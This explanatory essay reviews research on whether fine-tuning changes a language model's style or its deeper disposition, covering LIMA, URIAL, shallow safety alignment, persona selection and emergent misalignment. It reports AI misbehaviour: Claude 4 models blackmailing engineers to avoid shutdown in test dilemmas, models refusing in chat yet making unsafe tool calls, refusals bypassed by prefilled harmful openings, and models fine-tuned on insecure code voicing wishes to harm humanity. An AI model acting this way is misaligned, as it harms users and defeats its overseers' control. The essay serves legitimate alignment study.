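# How much fine-tuning it takes to change a language model's disposition

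## What fine-tuning changes, and what would count as a changed disposition

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. AI companies use it to turn a program that predicts text into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt that assistant to a hospital, a law firm or a game. It can change both how the model sounds and what it tends to do in situations absent from the fine-tuning data. Researchers disagree about how much training separates these two changes, partly because they measure training in different units and partly because they mean different things by "change".

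### From text predictor to assistant

Large language models learn in stages. In the first and largest, pre-training, a model processes up to tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to Florida's governor, gambling regulation and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

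Post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining, has three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example responses and raises the probability of every token in them. For a prompt x and an example response y, it minimizes −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed over the response's tokens. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. SFT therefore trains the model to reproduce every detail of the example text, useful or not, while RL reinforces responses the model already produces at least some of the time.

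Developers can also change a model's behaviour without training it, by writing a system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, also called parameters), and its effect ends when the developer deletes it.

Fine-tuning does alter weights, though not necessarily all of them. Low-rank adaptation, the subject of *LoRA* (2021), freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

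W' = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d by r and B is r by k, where the rank r is a small number that the experimenter picks. The correction then has r × (d + k) trainable numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. A model contains many such matrices, so the total is still large. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts it at about 3 million for Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, even at rank 1.

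### Style and disposition

Style is wording, tone and format, and it can change while the model's choices stay the same. Lambert's textbook gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply is to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm reply begins with sympathy, then gives nearly the same advice, to do a practice run and rest. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* has a clearer example, in which fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are asked where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one mentions rivers carving stone, but every version declines to help.

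A disposition is what a model tends to do across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training data. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) takes the term from psychology, where it means the tendencies that underlie a person's particular responses.

Suppose a company tunes two assistants to be cautious, using chat answers about medicines, ladders and household chemicals, and both learn to add warnings. The company then connects each assistant to a file system, which played no part in the tuning, and a user asks for more disk space. One assistant deletes a folder that holds the only copy of someone's photographs, then reminds the user to keep backups. The other asks before deleting the folder. Nobody could have told the two apart from their chat answers, but only the second has a cautious disposition, while the first has a cautious style.

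Real models show the same split. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available, such as tools for placing trades or changing a student's grade. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) still led to a tool call that broke a fixed safety rule. Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions also named the tools explicitly, so some of the gap may come from phrasing. Phrasing cannot explain the whole gap, however, because *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents single interactions in which a model declined a request in its text but carried it out with a tool call.

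The models in Gupta's study have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but Anthropic, a leading developer, has met a related problem. In tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which then consisted mostly of chat without tool use.

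Chat training can, however, also change how a model uses tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on just 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to the decision to call a tool, and harmless requests still worked. With the same recipe, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens, while Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests. This was a pilot with one run per set-up, so the number of successes and failures is weak evidence. But the failures show that a model can pass a test of harmful tool use without learning caution, because a model that never calls tools will always pass.

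Style and disposition are not perfectly distinct. Lambert points out that base models that learn through RL to write out intermediate steps, which seems like a change in format, also score higher on reasoning tests. In such cases, the disposition has changed if the model's choices have changed, regardless of the wording.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured agents' conduct and language separately in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 recorded agent runs, analysed a sample covering 80 models, and kept only the features that recurred across tasks and distinguished models from one another. The conduct features reduced to two traits, planful and deliberate, and the language features to four, including talkative and absolutist. A style can therefore be as stable as a pattern of conduct, so a stable change may be only a change in style.

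A model's description of itself is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the extraversion that models report on questionnaires and how energetic their language is when they work (r = 0.07). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). Calling a disposition "genuinely" changed is therefore a claim about behaviour. The assistant that stops before deleting the photographs is genuinely cautious in this sense if it takes similar care in many other unfamiliar tasks. The behavioural evidence doesn't settle whether it has any inner experience.

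### Four tests of a durable change

A new disposition can be real when tested but still fragile. Researchers check whether the behaviour spreads to subjects outside the training data, holds when the prompt pushes against it, lasts over long rollouts, and survives further training.

Spread is the easiest to quantify. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour with a short description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They fine-tune a model to show the persona on one subject, for instance by giving unsafe answers to medical questions. To measure how far the behaviour spread, they compare how often it appears in answers on that subject (in-domain) and on subjects absent from the training data, such as home repair (out-of-domain).

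For the file assistant, prompt pressure might be a system prompt that tells it to work fast and not bother the user. Gupta and colleagues tested this kind of pressure by varying the system prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, Mistral 7B's rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal rose from 25% to 49%, though Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 37% to 25%. Explicit safety reminders lowered the rate in all five models, but Qwen3-14B's was still 39%.

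A rollout is one complete run of a model through a conversation or an agent task. As it gets longer, the context fills with tool output, the user's replies and the model's own earlier text, and may stop resembling anything in the fine-tuning data. Lambert describes therapy-like conversations in which a model gradually drifts away from its default persona, the character it shows when the prompt doesn't specify another. Similarly, an assistant that asks before deleting something early in a rollout may no longer ask after hundreds of deletions.

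Most models are trained further, and that training may not preserve their caution, even when it is meant to change something else. For example, a developer might add a round of RL for coding, or a customer might fine-tune the model on tax forms.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others, since each measures something different. A system prompt that demands caution covers every subject, yet a single contrary line may cancel it, and fine-tuning could produce a tendency just as broad and just as easy to override. Training a model on one kind of temptation might instead produce a refusal that no prompt can override but that never appears in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues observed the narrowness, at least: training on scenarios built like their tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on held-out measures. Slow drift can happen without a hostile prompt,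 and a test that lasts one or two turns cannot detect it.

Further training changes a model's weights, whereas testing it with new subjects, contrary prompts or long runs leaves them fixed. Two models could behave identically under every prompt anyone tries and still differ in how much further training it would take to change them.

### Four ways to count the training

The most common measure of the amount of fine-tuning is the number of examples, or of the tokens in them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Another measure is the number of training steps, each of which updates the weights once using one batch of examples. LIMA used batches of 32 and 15 passes through the data, so its 1,000 examples yield 1,000 × 15 / 32, or about 470 steps. A third measure is the number of trainable parameters, the weights that training can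 change. In LIMA, all 65 billion were trainable.

The remaining unit is bits of information, and the count depends on which information is measured. One option is to measure the information in the training signal. SFT provides something to learn at every token, while an RL reward that marks each answer right or wrong provides at most one bit per answer. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that an RL run on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each, provides at most 320,000 bits.

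*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures how much information an update can hold by training LoRA adapters (the added matrices A and B) to memorize random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no pattern to exploit, so any improvement in predicting them must come from stored information. On a small test model, the adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

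Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much a task requires. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, they define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use a trained model's weights, which don't count toward its length. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so they wrote working programs and measured those, which gives an upper limit. A program may contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so the definition puts all three on one scale. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about 1.2 million bits, was enough for strong performance.

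These units can disagree enormously about the same piece of training. Take 1,000 examples in batches of 32:

| Set-up | Examples | Steps | Trainable parameters | Most the update could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, one pass | 1,000 | about 31 | 10 million | 20 to 34 million bits |
| LoRA adapter, fifteen passes | 1,000 | about 470 | 10 million | 20 to 34 million bits |
| Thirteen parameters, fifteen passes | 1,000 | about 470 | 13 | 208 bits |

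The adapter figures use the range that Tan and colleagues measured. The bottom row multiplies thirteen parameters by 16 bits each, the size of the update that improved a model's mathematics in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). All three runs use the same number of examples, but the bottom one trains about 1/770,000 as many parameters as the others. Training does not necessarily fill an adapter's capacity. With a right-or-wrong reward and one answer per example, a single pass would supply at most 1,000 bits.

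None of these units measures how much behaviour changed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

Researchers have drawn three broad conclusions about what fine-tuning does. The first, which Zhou and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly sets its style. The second is that a small update can change the model's whole character by shifting which of the personas from pre-training it enacts. This fits the account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The third is that the kind of training matters more than the amount, so a few examples that explain why an action is right can do more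 than many that only demonstrate it. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Kutasov and colleagues.

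## The view that fine-tuning mostly sets style

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023 to explain why LIMA, their lightly tuned model, did so well. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", whereas alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The "subdistribution of formats" is a subset of the kinds of text that the base model can already produce. A base model can continue a forum quarrel, a legal notice or a patient answer to a beginner's question, and on this view fine-tuning mainly makes the patient answer the usual one. If so, the model has little to learn from fine-tuning, and a small set of examples should be enough.

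### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues gathered 1,000 prompts with good responses. Three quarters came from the web: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. The team wrote 200 more and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on these examples alone, with no preference optimization or RL.

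Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with answers that other models gave in April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and in 65% that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. All of these models are now obsolete, but that doesn't affect the comparison between LIMA and Alpaca.

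In the LIMA experiments, fine-tuning a 7B model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers left its helpfulness scores flat, though more varied prompts and better responses raised them. Conversation improved with much less data. LIMA, whose training data contained no dialogues, failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns, while a version trained with 30 added dialogues failed in one of 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly teach a model to hold a conversation, so it probably already had the ability.

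However, the fact that a change took few examples doesn't establish that it was superficial. A superficial change should need few examples, but a deep one might too if the base model has already learned most of what it requires, and LIMA's results are consistent with both.

LIMA's handling of harmful requests suggests at least some of what it learned was shallow. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples dealt with such requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, yet gave advice to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog. Zhou and colleagues note that unsafe answers were more likely when the bad intent was implicit.

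### Which words change

LIMA's evidence was indirect, because it came from the quality of finished answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at individual tokens. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with a fine-tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

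The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, only 5% to 7% of the fine-tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", which organise an answer or set its tone. The models mostly agreed on facts. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, they agreed on the breed's name, weight and length. They also agreed more often later in an answer, and the base model could produce a fluent answer by itself once it had an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The".

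This supports the first half of the hypothesis well, since the chat model evidently used facts that the base model had. It is weaker evidence about disposition. The frequently shifted tokens also include "cannot" and "sorry", which Lin and colleagues count as stylistic. But a model that writes "I cannot" where its base version would have started on the instructions is refusing the request, and the rest of the answer follows from that. A count of changed tokens gives "cannot" the same weight as "However". At a rate of 5%, a 200-token answer has ten changed tokens, and any one of them could be the one that turns the answer into a refusal.

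The comparison is also limited because the base model always predicts the next token from the chat model's text, even after the two disagree. If the base model had continued from its own text, it might have produced an entirely different response after the first few tokens.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tried to get whole answers from base models without further training. Their method, URIAL, places a system prompt and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's question. The example answers address the user warmly, list their points and end with a summary. One of them answers a question about torturing a friend who stole money by comforting the user and explaining why torture would be wrong.

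OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-2-70b with the prompt scored 4.74 and its chat version 4.67. The smaller Llama-2-7b scored lower than its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47. Safety improved the most, rising for Llama-2-70b from 1.50 with a bare template to 4.96 with the URIAL prompt. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the base model must already have been able to refuse unsafe requests.

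Five months later, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that URIAL still fell short of fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established test of instruction following, especially with more capable base models. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap. They also traced much of the success of such prompts to the decoding settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues had themselves warned that mathematics, coding and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning. The exception for agents matters here because an agent's actions show whether it has a cautious disposition or only a cautious style.

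### Refusals and the first few tokens

The best evidence that fine-tuning teaches refusals no more deeply than it teaches greetings and bullet points comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer that another model had written. It measures how far each chat model's predictions differ from its base version's at each token of that answer.

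Their measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. If p(w) is the probability that the aligned model gives to a possible next token w, and q(w) is the base model's, then

KL = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

summed over every possible token. The result is zero when the models agree completely and grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model thinks unlikely. Suppose that only two openings are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". If the aligned model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.9 bits. If the split a few words later is 90 to 10 in one model and 88 to 12 in the other, it is about 0.003 bits. Per-token KL divergence is this number worked out separately for each position in the answer.

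Qi and colleagues found that the chat model's predictions of a harmful answer differed greatly from the untuned model's over the first few tokens, but much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals usually come in the first sentence, so even a deeply cautious model would differ from its base version mostly at the start of a response. The model's frequent failure to recover from a harmful opening is stronger evidence that its caution is shallow. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57%, although it had refused almost everything when it wrote its own opening.

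The reverse also worked. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can learn from ordinary writing that text starting with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to comply, so fine-tuning has to teach only the opening.

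Why would training stop there? The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(the rest of h | x, h₁)

where h₁ is its first token. If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. Nothing in the usual methods pushes on the second factor. People who write examples for SFT don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In RL, a model that always refuses at once never produces a harmful beginning, so it never receives a penalty for carrying on from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related explanation based on how models generate text: each new token has to fit the ones before it, which favours finishing an answer in the way it began.

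Different training data can therefore reduce this shallowness. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them together with ordinary instructions. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 2.8% with a harmful opening of five tokens, and from 57% to 4.5% with one of forty. The model lost little general quality, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model, down from 51.8%.

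*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from a staged form of preference training. Compared with standard DPO, the staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total and raised average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. Researchers still treat shallowness as the normal result of standard methods. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, does so in proposing that a model assess each request before answering.

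### Harm that the model registers but doesn't act on

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found strong signs that a model registers the harm in an answer even as it continues writing it. They studied chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek, partway through harmful and harmless answers of up to 500 tokens. At intervals they inserted the short marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and recorded the model's hidden states there, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

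The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time. The hidden states at the inserted marker became easier to separate as an answer went on, while those at the last ordinary word of the answer gave a much weaker signal.

The probe was trained on 30,000 labelled conversations, and its accuracy shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it. But Zhang and colleagues also let the models continue from the inserted marker, with no extra training, and most of the well-aligned ones then refused more than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens, but with the marker inserted it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. DeepSeek's model often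 failed to refuse even with the marker, though the probe still picked out its harmful answers almost perfectly.

So the model seems to link harm to refusal only at the start of a turn, while it recognises harm throughout the answer. This complicates the word "shallow" but doesn't quite refute the hypothesis. A model could have learned to recognise harmful text in pre-training, from all the writing about crime and injury. In that case fine-tuning added only the link to refusal, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts.

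The study also showed that training on recovery examples still helped, though less, when harmful openings were much longer than those in the training data, which were at most 100 tokens. After 500-token openings, a Gemma 2 model trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, whereas the ordinary version almost never did.

### How much the output layer can do alone

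Researchers had been calling alignment superficial without agreeing on how to measure it. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave the word a mechanical meaning. A language model first turns the text so far, x, into a final hidden state f(x). An output layer, the matrix W, then converts that state into a score for every possible next token:

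scores = W f(x)

Only f relates the words in the text to one another. Chen's team kept the base model's f frozen and added a trainable correction to W, so the new scores were (W + ΔW) f(x). They trained ΔW to bring the corrected model's token probabilities as close as possible to the aligned model's, as measured by KL divergence, a method called distillation. Whatever the corrected model gains is "superficial knowledge" in their sense, because f still processes the text in the same way and only the choice of words changes.

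Chen and colleagues tested the result on toxic language, harmful requests, truthfulness and grade-school mathematics. The table shows what share of the aligned model's improvement over its base version the output layer reproduced, calculated from their reported scores.

| Model | Toxicity | Safety | Truthfulness | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 62% |
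| Mistral 7B | 100% | 93% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 38% |

For the two Llama models combined, Chen and colleagues put the shares at 78% for truthfulness and 58% for mathematics. The safety and truthfulness tests had only 100 questions each, so modest differences between models may be noise. The gap between safety and mathematics is too large and too consistent to be noise.

In one of their examples, correcting the output layer gave the model the layout of a worked solution, which helped, but its arithmetic was still unreliable. A customer buys three kinds of pastry, costing $204, $160 and $330. The base model just added up the prices per dozen. The corrected model set out the steps as neatly as the aligned one and found all three amounts, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

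Whether the perfect safety scores show that refusal is only style depends on what "superficial" means. Chen's definition concerns where in the network a change happens, so a correction to the last layer counts as superficial even when it changes whether the model complies. The correction isn't small either, since the output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, many more than a typical low-rank adapter. The experiment does show that the base model's final hidden state already carries enough information to separate the harmful requests in the test from ordinary questions. Otherwise, no adjustment to the last layer could have made the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the ordinary questions. That fits the idea that recognition of harm comes largely from pre-training.

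Chen and colleagues' study also found a problem with LIMA. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the LIMA examples raised the share of harmful requests that drew the most harmful grade of answer, from 66% to 84% in the 7B model and from 80% to 82% in the 13B model. The URIAL prompt lowered it to 7% and 5%. A model can therefore learn the manner of a helpful assistant from 1,000 good examples without learning caution, and can even become more willing to help with harm, presumably because nearly all the examples show it helping.

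### What more examples add

The main objection to the hypothesis concerns its claim about abilities. If a model's skills all come from pre-training, a few examples should bring them out and further examples should add little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 15,000 depending on the task. The tasks were mathematics, coding, following instructions and answering questions that take several steps. Scores kept rising, and they followed a power law:

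P = a D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the formula gives about 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35.

A curve like this has no plateau, but it can be very flat. For the same model in coding, b is 23.43, so doubling the data raises the score by only about 3% of its value. Someone who saw only a small range of that curve could fairly call it saturated. A power law can't hold forever, because no score can exceed 100%.

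Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Mistakes in format, which is part of style, had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning kept falling up to the largest training set.

This also helps to explain why LIMA's scores stayed flat. The LIMA team had people and chatbots judge which answer was better. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA copy 14.7%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24%. On multi-step questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model. But the mathematics result shows that a preference test can reward an agreeable style over competence,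 which would make fine-tuning look complete as soon as the style was right.

Fine-tuning also affected what models could do with facts that were new to them. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pre-training. The model then correctly answered 37% of questions that required combining an event with another fact. A copy first trained on older multi-step questions got 55%. When the prompt supplied the events instead, the scores were 34% without the earlier training and 71% with it. The earlier training contained none of the news, so it must have improved how the model used information.

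Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend the hypothesis by restating it as a claim about program length, which allows scores to keep rising as the program grows. Higher accuracy also need not mean a new ability. A model that used to solve a problem once in five attempts and now solves it four times in five has become more reliable at something it could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) centres on whether training makes behaviour that was already within reach more likely or extends what the model can reach. Knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL does not settle this by itself. SFT on good enough demonstrations may teach behaviour that the model would never have produced, while RL that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify existing behaviour.

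Raghavendra's team studied only SFT and measured only skills, so their objection applies less directly to disposition than it seems to. A model might need thousands of examples to improve at algebra and far fewer to become cautious, or the other way round. Their result refutes the claim that fine-tuning teaches nothing but style, but it doesn't show how many examples it takes to change a model's disposition.

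### Where in the network fine-tuning acts

If fine-tuning only restyled the output, its effects should lie near the end of the network, where hidden states become words, and the largest changes do lie there. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, the two versions' hidden states were almost identical through most of the layers, then diverged sharply near the end. When the team fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the weights in the last layer moved about twice as far as those in the early layers.

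A large change isn't necessarily a useful one, so the researchers also trained one part of the network at a time. They divided each OLMo2 model into five blocks of layers and placed LoRA adapters in chosen blocks, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On grade-school mathematics, the 7B model reached 37.5% with adapters in a single middle block and 28% with adapters in every layer. Adapting only the last block worked badly. The 1B model scored 13.5% that way, compared with 19% with adapters in every layer.

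These scores call for some caution because the 7B model's best result beat those of the 13B model (30%) and the 32B model (32%), which suggests that the training settings didn't suit every model equally. Swapping blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models also changed scores on a test of general knowledge by only about 0.3 percentage points or less. But the advantage of the middle layers recurred across model sizes, and it agrees with Chen's finding that the output layer alone recovers little more than half of the gain in mathematics, and often less. Learning to solve problems seems to require changes in how the model processes a question, well before it selects the words of its answer.

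The layer-wise study's findings may not hold for refusal. The study covers only SFT and scores the adapted models on benchmarks, so it doesn't show where in the network a tendency such as caution would have to change.

### Single answers and lasting tendencies

Most of this literature shares that limitation. Human and AI judges rated LIMA and URIAL mainly on single answers, with only a few conversations. The work on shallow alignment varies how an answer begins, which tests whether refusal survives pressure, but it covers one behaviour in one setting. Chen and colleagues trained their output layers on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing, so their results apply to behaviour close to the training data. Experiments on further training have suggested that fine-tuning leaves a thin wrapper over older abilities, or that models revert towards their pre-trained behaviour,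 but these too mostly track particular skills and refusals.

Few of these studies test one tendency across many different situations. The output-layer experiment would be a good place to start. A model with only its last layer adapted could refuse every harmful question in the test and still delete the only copy of someone's photographs when a user asks for more disk space. Running the aligned model and the output-layer version through the same varied agent tasks would show whether they make the same choices. If they did, even caution in unfamiliar situations would require only a change in how the model turns its hidden states into words.

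## The view that a small update can change the whole character

Even if pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, fine-tuning may change much more than its style. Pre-training teaches a model how different kinds of people behave. If fine-tuning changes which kind of person the model imitates, the model's choices should change along with its wording, even on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Marks and colleagues, who credit earlier writers with the idea, call it the persona selection model and set out to gather the evidence.

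### One character among many

Much of the text in pre-training is about people who want things. In one story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to complete, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David, who secretly wants the same job, gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

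Chat training gives the model another character to write, the Assistant, who answers the user. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines this character, but the model is still writing a character. If they are right, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

On this view, a little data could have broad effects because a model that has read enough about people has learned which traits go together. Someone who cheats customers is more likely than average to lie to a friend, so an example of cheating customers is also evidence about how the character treats friends. Fine-tuning only has to make a combination of traits the model has already learned more probable. The file assistant that asks before deleting photographs might need only a few examples that mark it as a careful person.

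Marks and colleagues are confident that this account describes an important part of how current assistants work, but unsure how complete it is. The possibilities they describe range from a network that is a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to the characters it simulates, to one that has goals of its own and only acts the part of the Assistant. In the second case, a change of character might leave the network's own goals untouched. They also expect that much longer post-training could make the account less accurate, though they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

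### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. For example, some of the code let an attacker insert commands into a database, and some gave too many people access to a file. The answers didn't mention these flaws. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

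A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. These answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

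*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two controls that make the result hard to dismiss. The effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when it contained insecure code with an educational purpose. The second control is more informative because the model still learns to write insecure code, and only the reason for writing it changes. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, unlike someone who writes one for a security class. The persona selection model predicts that difference, but the idea that bad code simply damages the model does not.

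Developers can use the same trick deliberately in inoculation prompting. They change the training prompts so that the user asks for the bad behaviour, which makes the behaviour weak evidence about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

Even so, about four in five of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. The change extended far beyond code, but saying it affected "the whole character" is too strong, because the model usually behaved as before.

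### A single adjustable direction

Six thousand examples is a small dataset by industrial standards, and the change to the weights can be smaller still. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. At rank 1, the matrices A and B shrink to a column and a row of numbers. If h is the hidden state entering the layer, the output becomes

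W'h = Wh + A(Bh)

where Bh is a single number. The adapter can therefore only push the layer's output along one fixed direction, A, by an amount that depends on the input. It has no room for thousands of separate lessons about thousands of separate prompts. If pushing along one direction makes a model misbehave on many subjects, the original model must already have contained most of what that misbehaviour requires.

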